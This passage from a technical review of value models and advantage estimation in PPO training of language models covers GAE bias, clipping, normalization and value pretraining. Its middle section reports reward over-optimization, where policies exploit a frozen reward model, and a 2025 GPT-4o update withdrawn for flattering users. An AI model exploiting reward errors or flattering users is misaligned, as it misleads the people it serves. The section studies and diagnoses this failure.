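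The evidence from language models is less direct. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems with a verifiable reward, using a variant of PPO that limits the change in each token's probability instead of the ratio. Training was stable at $\lambda = 1$ but unstable at $\lambda = 0.99$. Restricting the value model's predictions to the range of possible scores made training stable at 0.99 too. Since this change affected only the value model, the value model's errors probably caused the instability.

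### A disputed equation

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, claim more than the theorem supports. They propose training the value model on full returns while calculating the policy's advantages with a lower $\lambda$. To justify this, they rewrite the GAE advantage in equation 8 as a mixture of short and long return estimates minus the prediction $\bar V(s_t)$. They then remove $\bar V(s_t)$, which is legitimate because it is a baseline, and conclude that an arbitrary value function "does not introduce additional bias", whatever the value of $\lambda$.

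But the equation's last line still contains the value function, because the paper defines an estimate that looks $k$ steps ahead as the sum of $k$ rewards and the prediction $\bar V(s_{t+k})$. These predictions depend on the chosen token and don't cancel. In the example above, with predictions of 0.2 and 0.6 and $\lambda = 0$, removing the baseline leaves the average gradient at −0.1 when it should be 0.25. Equation 8 therefore shows that subtracting the baseline prediction doesn't bias the gradient at any $\lambda$, but it shows this for the whole value function only at $\lambda = 1$.

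Su and colleagues (2026) prove that a fixed value model adds no bias at $\lambda = 1$, and they bound the bias at other values of $\lambda$ by the size of the model's errors. Qi and colleagues (2026) say that when $\lambda$ is below 1, any error at a prefix the policy visits biases the advantage. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also distinguishes $\lambda = 1$ from lower values. Schulman and colleagues had already stated in 2015 that only $\lambda = 1$ avoids this bias with any value function.

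Yuan and colleagues' proposal to set $\lambda$ separately for the value model and the policy doesn't depend on the disputed claim. Full returns are unbiased targets for the value model, so training on them can make its predictions more accurate, which reduces the bias in policy advantages computed from those predictions. Qi and colleagues use separate settings for this reason.

### Reused responses and clipping

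PPO makes several updates from one batch, so after the first update the responses come from a slightly older policy. Multiplying by a probability ratio can correct for this. If the old policy $\mu$ wrote the token, the baseline's average contribution becomes

$$b(s_t)\sum_a \mu(a \mid s_t)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)}{\mu(a \mid s_t)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s_t),$$

in which $\mu$ cancels and the sum is zero as before. Reusing responses therefore doesn't by itself make a wrong baseline harmful.

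PPO's per-token ratio introduces errors even with a perfect value model. It corrects the probability of one token, but the old policy also generated the prefix before that token and the continuation that determined the return. A full correction uses the ratio for the whole response, as *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) does in its version of the unbiased estimator. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) points out that this ratio can grow or shrink exponentially with length. If the current policy gives each of 500 tokens a probability 1 per cent higher than the old one did, the response gets a weight of about 145. PPO's per-token ratios avoid such weights but leave some bias.

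Clipping makes the value model's errors matter again, because whether PPO clips a token depends partly on the sign of its advantage. Suppose the policy generated a batch when X and Y each had probability 0.5, and earlier updates on that batch have raised X to 0.62. The probability ratios are now 1.24 for X and 0.76 for Y, both outside PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2. With the accurate baseline of 0.5, X has a positive advantage and Y a negative one. Each ratio has passed the limit in the direction its advantage pushes it, so neither token contributes any gradient.

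With a baseline of 5, the advantages are −4 for X and −5 for Y. PPO still clips Y, but it applies the full correction to X, because X now appears to be a bad token that has become more likely. The average gradient on X's logit is −0.94. Without clipping it would be +0.24, because the two large errors would cancel, but clipping removes the one from Y. The damage is limited in this example, because Y contributes again once the probability of X falls below 0.6.

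*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) derives a related result for an algorithm that caps the importance ratio of the whole response. A positive baseline pushes the policy to become more deterministic, while a negative one discourages it from raising any response's ratio above the cap. In both cases the baseline affects which policy training favours, as well as the noise in the gradient estimate.

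Su and colleagues' convergence bound has separate terms for reusing a finite batch, for the current policy's drift from the one that generated the batch, and for clipping. All of these terms remain when $\lambda = 1$. The bound relies on strong assumptions, including that the value model can represent the true values exactly, and Su and colleagues do not claim that it covers training large neural networks in general.

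### Rescaling the advantages

Many programs normalize advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. *ResT* (2025) shows that if these were the exact mean and standard deviation under the current policy, normalization would change the average gradient's length but not its direction. But batch statistics depend slightly on each response they rescale, which adds a bias inversely proportional to the number of responses. This is why *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes normalization as a practical trick that changes the exact gradient direction.

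Normalization changes the gradient's length more as the policy improves. When X and Y are equally likely, the average gradient is 0.25 without normalization and 0.5 with it. When the policy writes X 99 per cent of the time, these fall to about 0.01 and 0.1, a drop by a factor of about 25 without normalization but only about 5 with it. If every response succeeds and the only remaining advantages are value-model errors of about 0.01 in either direction, normalization scales them up to about 1. Qi and colleagues object to normalization for this reason and because it can change an advantage's sign.

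*SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on agents that use tools over several turns, defends batch normalization, arguing that the mean and standard deviation don't depend on the next policy and so don't change which policy is best for that batch. The two arguments are compatible, because training takes a limited step towards that policy and normalization affects the size of the step. Experiments haven't settled how much normalization matters. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's reasoning model, found no significant difference between normalizing within a minibatch, normalizing within each prompt's responses, and not normalizing at all, but it used GRPO, which has no value model. Qi and colleagues' experiment, which a later section covers, favoured leaving normalization out.

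### Giving the value model hidden information

Only training uses the value model, so its input can include information that the policy doesn't receive, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem. *Le Critique* gives a sufficient condition for this to add no bias at $\lambda = 1$, which is that the hidden information $z$ is statistically independent of the policy's next token given the prefix. Knowing $z$ then doesn't change the token probabilities, so the earlier proof applies with $b(s_t, z)$ in place of $b(s_t)$.

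A reference answer or grading rubric satisfies the condition because it was fixed before the policy generated anything. Other responses to the same prompt, along with their scores, also satisfy it if the policy sampled them independently. The rest of the current response, its score and any later feedback on it violate the condition because the chosen token can affect them. If the value model in the two-token example received the response's score as input, it could predict 1 after the policy sampled X and 0 after it sampled Y. Every advantage would then be zero and the policy would learn nothing, even though the value model's predictions would match the scores exactly.

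Hidden information can reduce noise by making the return easier to predict. In the shirt problem, a value model given the answer of $50 can more easily predict that a calculation leading to $48 will fail. With $\lambda$ below 1, the condition still keeps the subtracted prediction from causing bias, but errors in the later predictions cause bias as before. Both *Le Critique* and Qi and colleagues report benefits from hidden information in experiments described in a later section.

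### When the reward model is wrong

None of these cancellations correct an error in the reward model's score. Suppose people think X deserves 1 and Y deserves 0, but the reward model gives them 0.4 and 0.6. With $\lambda = 1$, fresh samples and a perfect value model, the average gradient on X's logit is $0.25 \times (0.4 - 0.6) = -0.05$, so the policy learns to write Y. A more accurate value model only makes this gradient less noisy. The gradient still points the wrong way, because the value model predicts the reward model's scores, not what people want.

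A reward-model error that is the same for every response to a prompt is harmless, but any other error changes the optimal policy. With a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.05$, overrating one response by 0.1 makes the optimal policy's odds of choosing it over a correctly scored response $e^{0.1/0.05}$, or about 7.4, times too high.

The value model keeps learning from new returns during training, which can correct its errors, but the reward model is normally frozen. The policy learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, including some that it scores too highly. As these overrated responses become more common, part of the rise in the average score comes from the reward model's errors. Researchers call this reward over-optimization.

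Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with an artificial setup. A reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human judges. It labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers used the labels to train smaller reward models, which they called proxies. They then trained policies against the proxies and scored the results with the original model. The proxy's score kept rising, but the original model's score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they described the original model's score with the curve

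$$d\,(\alpha - \kappa \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ are constants fitted to the data. Larger proxies and more training comparisons reduced the problem. A KL penalty didn't improve the score that the original model gave at a particular divergence, so in these experiments it worked much like stopping training earlier. The setup leaves out the errors and disagreements of real human judges.

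A similar failure occurred in a product in 2025. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. This is an account of one incident, not a controlled experiment, so it doesn't establish how much each change contributed.

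### Telling the two failures apart

The most useful comparison is between the reward model's average score on new responses and people's opinion of the same responses. If the score rises while people like the responses less, the policy is probably exploiting the reward model. Value-model errors alone wouldn't normally produce this pattern, because they usually make the score stall, swing widely or fall.

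| Observation | Suggests value-model error | Suggests reward-model error |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's average score | Stalls, swings or falls | Keeps rising |
| Human preference for the responses | Roughly follows the score | Falls, or stops improving, as the score rises |
| Predictions compared with full returns | Poor | Can be good |
| Effect of setting $\lambda = 1$ and using more responses | Often helps | Doesn't correct the error |

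A falling score can have other causes, such as a learning rate that is too high, so a practitioner should also test each network directly. One can test the value model by comparing its predictions with the average return over many sampled continuations, as Wang and colleagues did. One can test the reward model by asking people to compare pairs of the current policy's responses and checking how often the model gives the preferred response a higher score. Its accuracy on the original validation data isn't enough, because the policy's responses may now be very different from the ones in that data.

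Some training curves are misleading. Explained variance should be computed against the full returns, because the value model can easily match a target that includes its own predictions. In one of Qi and colleagues' runs, explained variance measured against such targets quickly approached 1 while the policy's training remained unstable. The average of normalized advantages is also uninformative, because normalization always sets it to zero. Response length can help diagnose problems when the reward doesn't depend on it. Yuan and colleagues used a rule to check answers, so when responses became much shorter and validation results fell early in training, they examined the advantages and traced the problem to the value model.

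Human evaluators can detect a reward-model error only if they don't make the same error. OpenAI's offline tests of the GPT-4o update looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway.

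## Starting the value model from the reward model, and long responses

When reinforcement learning begins, the value model hasn't trained on any returns, so its first predictions depend entirely on its initial weights. Many developers copy those weights from the reward model. This seemed to work for summaries and chat responses, but in 2025 researchers at ByteDance blamed it for the collapse of PPO on mathematics problems that need thousands of tokens of reasoning.

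### Why developers copy the reward model

A reward model has learned to recognize features of a text that raise or lower the text's score. A value model needs many of the same features to predict that score. If it starts from a copy of the reward model's weights, it doesn't have to relearn those features from responses that each provide only one score.

Stiennon and colleagues mention starting the value model from the reward model in one sentence of their main text, and again in an appendix as something that a separate value network makes possible. The experiment in that appendix compares separate networks with a shared one, not different starting weights. The separate value network presumably started from the reward model, so part of its advantage may have come from those weights. Huang and colleagues write that copying the weights can greatly improve the first updates to the policy, but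 they cite earlier work for this and didn't test it. Ivison and colleagues also started their value models from reward models, following InstructGPT. Of the four other open-source programs in their comparison, one did the same and the other three started from an ordinary language model.

Two groups have compared starting weights for the value model, both using learned reward models. Zheng and colleagues (2023) called the reward model a "less-than-perfect choice" because a value model must judge every step, while a reward model judges only the whole response. In their experiments, though, starting from the reward model or from the supervised language model led to similar results. In the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), the value model that started from the reward model had larger losses for the first few iterations, but after about 20 it had lower losses and the policy earned higher rewards.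 InternLM2's developers copied everything except the reward model's output layer, so their value model inherited the reward model's internal representation of text.

### How copied weights could shorten responses

A value model that starts as a complete copy of the reward model makes poor predictions at first, because the reward model's outputs before the end token are untrained and mostly negative. In Huang and colleagues' example summary, the outputs at the first six tokens were between −7.0 and −4.5, and the final score was 0.65. With $\lambda = 1$ and no penalties, the token after each of those positions would have an advantage of roughly 5 to 8, even if it was ordinary.

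Yuan and colleagues saw this pattern while training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics. A rule gave correct answers +1 and wrong ones −1, with no penalty for diverging from the reference model. The value model started from a learned reward model, even though no such model scored the responses. Soon after training began, the responses became much shorter and AIME scores fell.

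Because the rule ignores length, Yuan and colleagues looked for the cause in the value model's predictions and the advantages, plotting both by position in the response. Near the beginning, predictions were lowest and advantages were highest. They concluded that PPO taught the policy to favour early tokens, which made it write less.

Suppose a four-token response scores 0.75 and none of its tokens affects the expected score, so the true value is 0.75 throughout. The value model's predictions start too low and improve towards the end, which inflates the advantages.

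| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value before the token | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Predicted value before the token | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Residual | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Advantage at $\lambda = 1$ | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Advantage at $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0 |
| True advantage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the first three tokens seems to improve the response by 0.25, but only the value model's prediction has improved. GAE adds up these residuals from each token to the end of the response, so the first token gets the most undeserved credit.

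### Testing the explanation

The plots are good evidence that early advantages were too high, but it is less clear why that would make responses shorter. At each prefix, the policy chooses among possible next tokens rather than between an early token and a late one. In the example with $\lambda = 1$, every possible first token would have received the same extra 0.75. By the baseline proof in the previous section, such an error cancels in the average gradient for responses from the current policy, so it would add noise without favouring short responses.

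But Yuan and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 0.95, and at that setting errors at later prefixes, which depend on the chosen token, don't generally cancel. This matters most in the choice between stopping and continuing. Suppose the policy has written a complete answer that will score 0.75 whether the response ends now or continues with 100 more tokens of checking. Suppose also that the value model predicts 0.25 for every unfinished response.

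| Next token | True advantage | Advantage at $\lambda = 1$ | Advantage at $\lambda = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of response | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First token of the check | 0 | 0.5 | 0.003 |

If the policy stops, the program immediately credits the whole score, which is 0.5 more than the value model predicted. If the policy continues, the same error of 0.5 comes 100 tokens later, and only $0.95^{100}$ of it reaches the first token of the check. At $\lambda = 1$ the two errors are equal and cancel, but at $\lambda = 0.95$ training makes stopping more likely. A phrase such as "the final answer is" could get a similar advantage if it makes the text look more complete and so raises the copied model's output.

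This mechanism is an inference from the GAE formula, not a finding by Yuan and colleagues. A run with the copied weights and a policy $\lambda$ of 1 would help to test it, but they don't report one. *CUDA Agent* (2026), which covers training a language model to write fast programs for graphics processors, reports the opposite symptom. When the value model wasn't trained before policy training began, the agent's interactions became excessively long and training eventually collapsed. So a poorly prepared value model doesn't always shorten responses, and the effect probably depends on which continuations it underestimates.

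Stiennon and colleagues also started the value model from the reward model and used a $\lambda$ of 0.95, but they saw no such collapse, and their policies learned to write longer summaries. The summaries had fewer than 48 tokens, so even the first token of the longest ones received about 9 per cent of the score directly. People also preferred summaries that covered more of the post, which would have worked against any bias towards stopping.

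### Training the value model first

Yuan and colleagues' first remedy is value pretraining. They freeze the policy, have it generate responses continuously, and train only the value model, using full returns as targets. Once its predictions stop improving, they save it to initialize later runs. (They write that the loss and explained variance should both be low at this point, but explained variance should be high.) After pretraining, early tokens no longer had inflated advantages and responses no longer collapsed in length.

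During pretraining, the value model's loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly. Yuan and colleagues think that the quick phase brings the outputs into the right range, and that in the slow phase the network learns which tokens are better than others. To find out how much of the slow phase was useful, they started PPO from value models with different amounts of pretraining and compared the policies after 100 steps.

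| Steps of value pretraining | AIME (%) | GPQA, graduate-level science (%) | Codeforces, programming contests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20.6 | 43.9 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 30.1 | 48.5 | 8.6 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 48.4 | 8.9 |

They suggest that the value model began to overfit after 100 steps. The evidence is weak, because only the AIME result fell noticeably and one year of the AIME has just 30 questions. The improvement from 50 to 100 steps is more convincing, since it appears in all three columns.

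Zheng and colleagues had already recommended pretraining the value model in 2023, after finding that it made PPO with a learned reward more stable, and InternLM2's developers trained theirs for 50 iterations with the policy frozen. An untrained value model can be far less accurate than predicting the same number for every prefix. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), which trains on mathematics, explained variance was −32 at the start, meaning that the variance of the prediction errors was 33 times the variance of the returns. After 800 training steps, explained variance had reached about 0.55.

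Pretraining also depends on which responses the value model is trained on. *S3AC* (2026), another method for training reasoning models, argues that a larger dataset may still contain too few responses that are both long and correct. If nearly all the long responses are failures, the value model could learn to treat length as a sign of failure, which would again train the policy away from long reasoning. *S3AC* also found that the new output layer produced most of the gradient early in pretraining. Training programs often shrink the whole gradient when it exceeds a limit, so the output layer's large gradient slowed learning in the rest of the network. Raising the limit from 1 to 10 reduced this effect.

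Pretraining teaches the value model to predict returns for the starting policy, so it must keep learning as the policy changes. InternLM2's developers and *S3AC* both set the value model's learning rate to five times the policy's, and *S3AC* also trained the value model twice on each batch. *T1* (2026), which trains agents that work in a computer terminal, also trained the policy during the warm-up but saved only the value model. Because that value model had learned from a policy that was then discarded, it needed a brief recalibration before the main run.

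To save time, Ivison and colleagues generated responses to 512 prompts at once and trained on them in groups of 64. They computed the value model's predictions before the first group, so the predictions were out of date for later groups. Training became severely unstable, and they found that the value model was not learning fast enough to give reliable advantages. Recomputing the predictions for each group fixed the problem.

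### Separate settings of $\lambda$

The second remedy is to use $\lambda = 1$ for the value model's targets and a lower $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages. In the example where the value model predicts 0.25 and the response scores 0.75, the target for a prefix 100 tokens before the last one is 0.75 at $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 0.95$ it is 0.253, so training on it would barely correct the error.

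Full returns are noisier targets, but Yuan and colleagues argue that the value model tolerates noise better than the policy does. They also offer a proof, disputed in the previous section, that separate settings for the two add no bias. The table gives their results on the AIME with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

| Method | AIME (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| PPO with value pretraining | 29.4 |
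| PPO with value pretraining and separate $\lambda$ | 41.9 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |

Pretraining alone did not beat GRPO, but the two changes together did. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, their lead widened, with a score of 48.8 per cent against GRPO's 38.9. GRPO did slightly better on the science questions, scoring 49.4 per cent against 48.8.

In another set of runs, Yuan and colleagues kept $\lambda$ at 1 for the value model and varied it for the policy.

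| Policy $\lambda$ | AIME (%) | GPQA (%) | Codeforces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 | 48.1 | 11.7 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 | 48.7 | 12.8 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 | 48.3 | 11.4 |
| 1 | 29.4 | 46.9 | 8.4 |

The two tables don't quite fit the paper's description of them. The paper gives $\lambda = 0.95$ for the policy in the full method, but the 41.9 per cent in the first table matches the second table's result for $\lambda = 0.99$. The first table's 29.4 per cent for pretraining alone matches the second table's result for $\lambda = 1$. If that run did use $\lambda = 1$ for both networks, the first table shows the benefit of lowering $\lambda$ for the policy but not the harm of lowering it for the value model, which was the reason for separating the settings. The match isn't conclusive, because the Codeforces results for the two 29.4 per cent runs differ (9.9 and 8.4).

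These experiments all used a verifiable reward. The InternLM2 report has some evidence from a learned reward, where larger values of $\lambda$ gave higher rewards and the developers settled on 0.99. Separate values of $\lambda$ for the policy and the value model have since become common in work on reasoning. *S3AC* uses them, and Wang and colleagues kept $\lambda$ at 1 for the value model while testing several values for the policy.

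### How the score's direct weight fades

The score's direct weight in a token's advantage is $\lambda^{T-t}$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, this is only about 0.006 for a token 100 steps before the last one. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.99 increases that weight to 0.37, but the weight for a token 1,000 steps before the last one is still only about 0.00004. In a long piece of reasoning, the score therefore contributes almost nothing directly to most tokens' advantages.

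An accurate value model would still pass the signal on. In the shirt problem, the residual at "add" would be −1.2 even if another 1,000 tokens followed, because the model would have learned from the scores of earlier responses that the mistake leads to failure.

In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, a policy $\lambda$ of 0.95 beat $\lambda = 1$ by about 12 points on the AIME, which suggests that their value model passed on some of the signal. If the value model had been useless, a $\lambda$ of 0.95 should have been disastrous for responses thousands of tokens long.

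With an inaccurate value model, raising $\lambda$ slightly may not help much. *SeeUPO* derives a limit on how far a GAE advantage can be from the true one. If no prediction is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, the error in the advantage is at most

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{1+\gamma-2\gamma\lambda}{1-\gamma\lambda}.$$

With discounting, this limit falls towards $\varepsilon$ as $\lambda$ approaches 1. Language models normally use $\gamma = 1$, which makes the limit $2\varepsilon$ for every $\lambda$ below 1. For a finite response, the limit is lower, at $(2-\lambda^{T-t})\varepsilon$, but 1,000 steps before the last token it is still almost exactly $2\varepsilon$ whether $\lambda$ is 0.95 or 0.99. The longer the response, the closer $\lambda$ must be to 1 to reduce the worst case noticeably.

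### Making $\lambda$ depend on length

*VAPO* (2025), a later system from ByteDance, chooses the policy's $\lambda$ separately for each response. GAE gives the residuals weights of $1, \lambda, \lambda^2$ and so on, which in a response of unlimited length would add up to $1/(1-\lambda)$. VAPO makes this total proportional to the actual length $L$:

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha L, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}.$$

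The constant $\alpha$ sets the horizon of the advantage estimate as a fraction of the response length. VAPO uses $\alpha = 0.05$, so a token's advantage depends mainly on the next 5 per cent of the response.

| Response length | $\lambda$ | Score's weight falls to roughly a third at |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 0.9 | 10 tokens before the last |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.98 | 50 tokens before the last |
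| 10,000 tokens | 0.998 | 500 tokens before the last |

For responses shorter than 400 tokens, the rule lowers $\lambda$ below the usual 0.95. *VAPO* argues that advantages in short responses suffer more from noise than from bias. Below 20 tokens the formula gives a negative number, so a program needs to set a minimum value for $\lambda$.

VAPO's setting doesn't carry the score directly to the beginning of a long response either. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* shows that the score's weight at the first token approaches $e^{-1/\alpha}$ as the response gets longer. With $\alpha = 0.05$ that is about two billionths, so nearly all the information about early tokens still has to come from the value model. Qi and colleagues preferred $\alpha = 0.4$, which gives the first token a weight of about 8 per cent. The setting that worked well in *Le Critique*, $\lambda = 0.999888$ for responses of up to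 8,192 tokens, corresponds to $\alpha \approx 1.1$ at that length.

Setting $\lambda$ from the response's length can also introduce a bias that a fixed $\lambda$ doesn't have, because the length depends on what the policy writes later. Suppose that ten tokens after some choice, the policy either finishes a correct response of 200 tokens or goes on to write a wrong one of 10,000, with equal probability. Correct responses score 1 and wrong ones 0, so the residual at that point is either +0.5 or −0.5, and averages zero. But the rule multiplies the positive residual by $0.9^{10}$, or 0.35, and the negative one by $0.998^{10}$, or 0.98. The average contribution to the advantage of the earlier choice is then −0.16, even with a perfect value model. *VAPO* doesn't measure this effect, so it's hard to know whether it matters in practice.

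VAPO combines the length rule with value pretraining, separate $\lambda$ settings and four other changes to PPO. The VAPO paper trains Qwen2.5-32B with a verifiable reward, then removes one change at a time. The results are averages over 32 attempts at the 2024 AIME.

| System | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| Without value pretraining | 11 |
| Without separate $\lambda$ | 33 |
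| Without length-adaptive $\lambda$ | 45 |
| Without a higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| Without equal weight for every token in the batch | 53 |
| Without extra training on correct responses | 54 |
| Without several responses to each prompt | 55 |

Removing value pretraining caused the largest loss and the same collapse as in ordinary PPO. This doesn't establish why responses shorten, because at $\alpha = 0.05$ the advantages still rely heavily on the value model's later predictions. The result for separate $\lambda$ settings is more informative than Yuan and colleagues' result. *VAPO* attributes the 27-point drop to the score shrinking as it propagates back through the response, which suggests that this run also used a lower $\lambda$ for the value model. The seven losses add up to more than twice VAPO's total improvement over PPO, so the effects of the changes depend on each other and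 none accounts for a fixed share of the improvement.

Giving every token in the batch equal weight may help partly by correcting for a poor value model. The PPO baseline first averaged the loss within each response, so a token in a 100-token response had ten times the weight of one in a 1,000-token response. If the value model is 0.5 too low everywhere, every advantage is 0.5 too high at $\lambda = 1$. Averaging within responses gives this error more weight on tokens that lead to short responses, so it no longer cancels. *VAPO* justifies equal weighting differently, arguing that bad patterns in long responses had too little weight for training to suppress them.

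VAPO scored 60 per cent, compared with 50 for DAPO, which has no value model, and it reached DAPO's score in 60 per cent as many training steps. Three runs of VAPO all peaked at 60 or 61. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the value model, because VAPO also trains the policy to imitate its own correct responses. VAPO still scored 54 without that step, so the imitation probably explains only part of the gap.

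## How accurately trained value models judge unfinished responses

VAPO's results suggest that a value model can be worth training, but benchmark scores are only indirect evidence of how accurate its predictions are. A more direct test compares each prediction with the average score of many continuations from the same prefix, which estimates the true value $V$. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 192 of 256 continuations are correct, the estimate is 0.75. With $K$ continuations, its standard error is $\sqrt{V(1-V)/K}$, which is at most about 0.031 for 256.

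*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2025; first posted in 2024) estimated the ground-truth value of each reasoning step from 256 continuations. These estimates apply only to the policy checkpoint that generated the continuations, so the researchers had to repeat the sampling for every checkpoint they tested.

### High explained variance, poor choices

A value model can predict returns well and still be of little use for comparing tokens. Suppose half the training problems are easy and half are hard, and the policy solves the easy ones 80 per cent of the time on average and the hard ones 20 per cent. For each problem, half the response prefixes have a true value 0.15 above the problem's average and half have one 0.15 below. A value model whose predictions depend only on the problem's difficulty would predict 0.8 for every prefix on an easy problem and 0.2 for every prefix on a hard one.

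| Test | What the researcher compares | Result for this value model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the return | Predictions and true values over many prefixes | Explained variance of 0.8 |
| Ranking next steps | Predictions after different continuations of one prefix | No better than chance |
| Tracking changes | Predictions at two points in one response | Never predicts a change |

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models, with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, on school and competition mathematics with a verifiable reward. Explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which they took as a sign that the value models were well trained. They measured it against estimated true values. It would be lower against the returns of single responses, because those depend partly on chance. They then sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the 7-billion-parameter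 system's value model gave its highest prediction to the best one. For most of training, it picked the best step about as often as a random guess would, and it improved only slightly.

The value model's predictions were also less accurate later in a response. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the model can rely on memory early in a response, where prefixes resemble those in its training data, but has to generalize once the responses diverge.

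The ranking test is difficult because most reasoning steps hardly change the probability of success, so the best of five may be only slightly better than the others. But this difficulty can't fully explain the poor result, since averages over just nine continuations identified the best step with high accuracy.

### Sampling continuations during training

Kazemnejad and colleagues' method, VinePPO, replaces the value model with those nine-continuation averages. It splits each response into reasoning steps, mainly at line breaks and punctuation, then restarts the policy nine times from the beginning of each step and averages the scores. The advantage of a step is the average after it minus the average before it, and every token in the step receives that advantage. The policy doesn't train on the extra continuations.

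Suppose eight of nine continuations sampled from just before a step are correct, and three of nine sampled from just after it are. The step's estimated advantage is 3/9 − 8/9, or about −0.56. This estimate is noisy, but the gradient is correct on average with any number of continuations, even one, because each fraction is an unbiased estimate of the true value at that point.

The PPO runs in the comparison used $\lambda = 1$, which had worked best in a search between 0.95 and 1. At that setting, the value model's poor rankings made the updates noisier without biasing them, so VinePPO's improvement over PPO is probably due mostly to lower noise. The difference is greatest when the outcome is already settled. If every continuation succeeds both before and after a step, VinePPO gives the step an advantage of exactly zero and doesn't adjust its tokens, while PPO adjusts them according to the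 value model's error.

| | 1.1-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, seconds per training step | 80 | 312 |
| VinePPO, seconds per training step | 380 | 583 |
| Reduction in steps needed to match PPO's best accuracy | 9 times | 2.8 times |
| Reduction in total time needed | 3.0 times | 1.5 times |

VinePPO also saves memory because it doesn't need a value model. The value model for the larger policy and the data for training it would take up 112 GB. VinePPO exceeded PPO's best accuracy, even though Kazemnejad and colleagues had tuned the settings for PPO. When they made sampling more random, VinePPO learned faster, but PPO did not benefit and diverged at the most random setting. More random sampling produces more varied prefixes, whose values are harder for a value model to predict.

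The responses in these experiments had at most 1,024 tokens. A response with ten steps needs 90 continuations, each about half its length on average, so the program generates roughly 45 times as many tokens as the response contains. A response with ten times as many tokens and steps would need a hundred times as many extra tokens. If a trained value model can be made accurate enough, it would need much less compute for long reasoning.

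### The direction of a change

Wang and colleagues tested whether a value model's predictions rise and fall correctly within one response, whereas Kazemnejad and colleagues' ranking test compares alternatives to a step. They chose nine points in each response, from 10 to 90 per cent of its length, and estimated the true value at each point from 128 continuations. They checked whether the value model's prediction changed in the same direction as the estimate between neighbouring points. When the policy made the false statement described earlier, that "the only solution is x=0", the value model's prediction rose by 0.036, although the response had almost no chance of success left.

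Over the whole sample, the PPO value model got the direction of change right 50.3 per cent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9 per cent at the last. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model being trained on mathematics. The 45.9 per cent figure covers 1,991 changes. If these were independent, its standard error would be about 1.1 percentage points, so the drop below 50 per cent is probably not due to chance alone. Wang and colleagues don't identify a cause.

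Even a perfect value model would score below 100 per cent on this test, because the estimates are noisy too. If the true change is half a standard error, the estimated change has the right sign only about 69 per cent of the time. But noise isn't the main problem, since in a related test with a frozen policy, an ordinary value model was right only 51.2 per cent of the time even on changes larger than one standard error.

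### Adding up changes in the log-odds

Wang and colleagues' method, TPPO, changes how the value model produces its predictions. An ordinary value model makes a separate prediction at each prefix. TPPO's value model outputs a number $f_i$ at each position, and its prediction depends on the sum of these numbers so far:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f_i\right).$$

The function $\sigma$ also turns a difference between reward-model scores into a probability. The first output represents the log-odds of success given only the prompt, and each later output represents a change in those log-odds. This follows from the Bayes formula, in which each token multiplies the odds of success by a factor, because multiplying the odds by a factor adds its logarithm to the log-odds.

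Suppose the first output is 0, so the prediction for the prompt is 0.5. If the policy then writes a token that doubles the odds of success, the correct output is 0.69 and the prediction rises to 0.67. If it next makes a serious mistake and the output is −3, the prediction falls to 0.09. Harmless tokens after the mistake need outputs of 0 to keep the prediction there. An ordinary value model would have to detect the mistake again from each later prefix.

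The training data is the same as in PPO, with the final score as the target at every prefix. TPPO's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the value model gave to the actual result. No target tells the network how large an individual change should be. Each output affects all the later predictions, so its gradient combines their errors:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=i}^{T}\big(\hat V(s_t) - R\big).$$

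The Bayes formula describes the true values. It doesn't guarantee that the network will learn the right changes from these errors.

### Two points of accuracy and eight points on benchmarks

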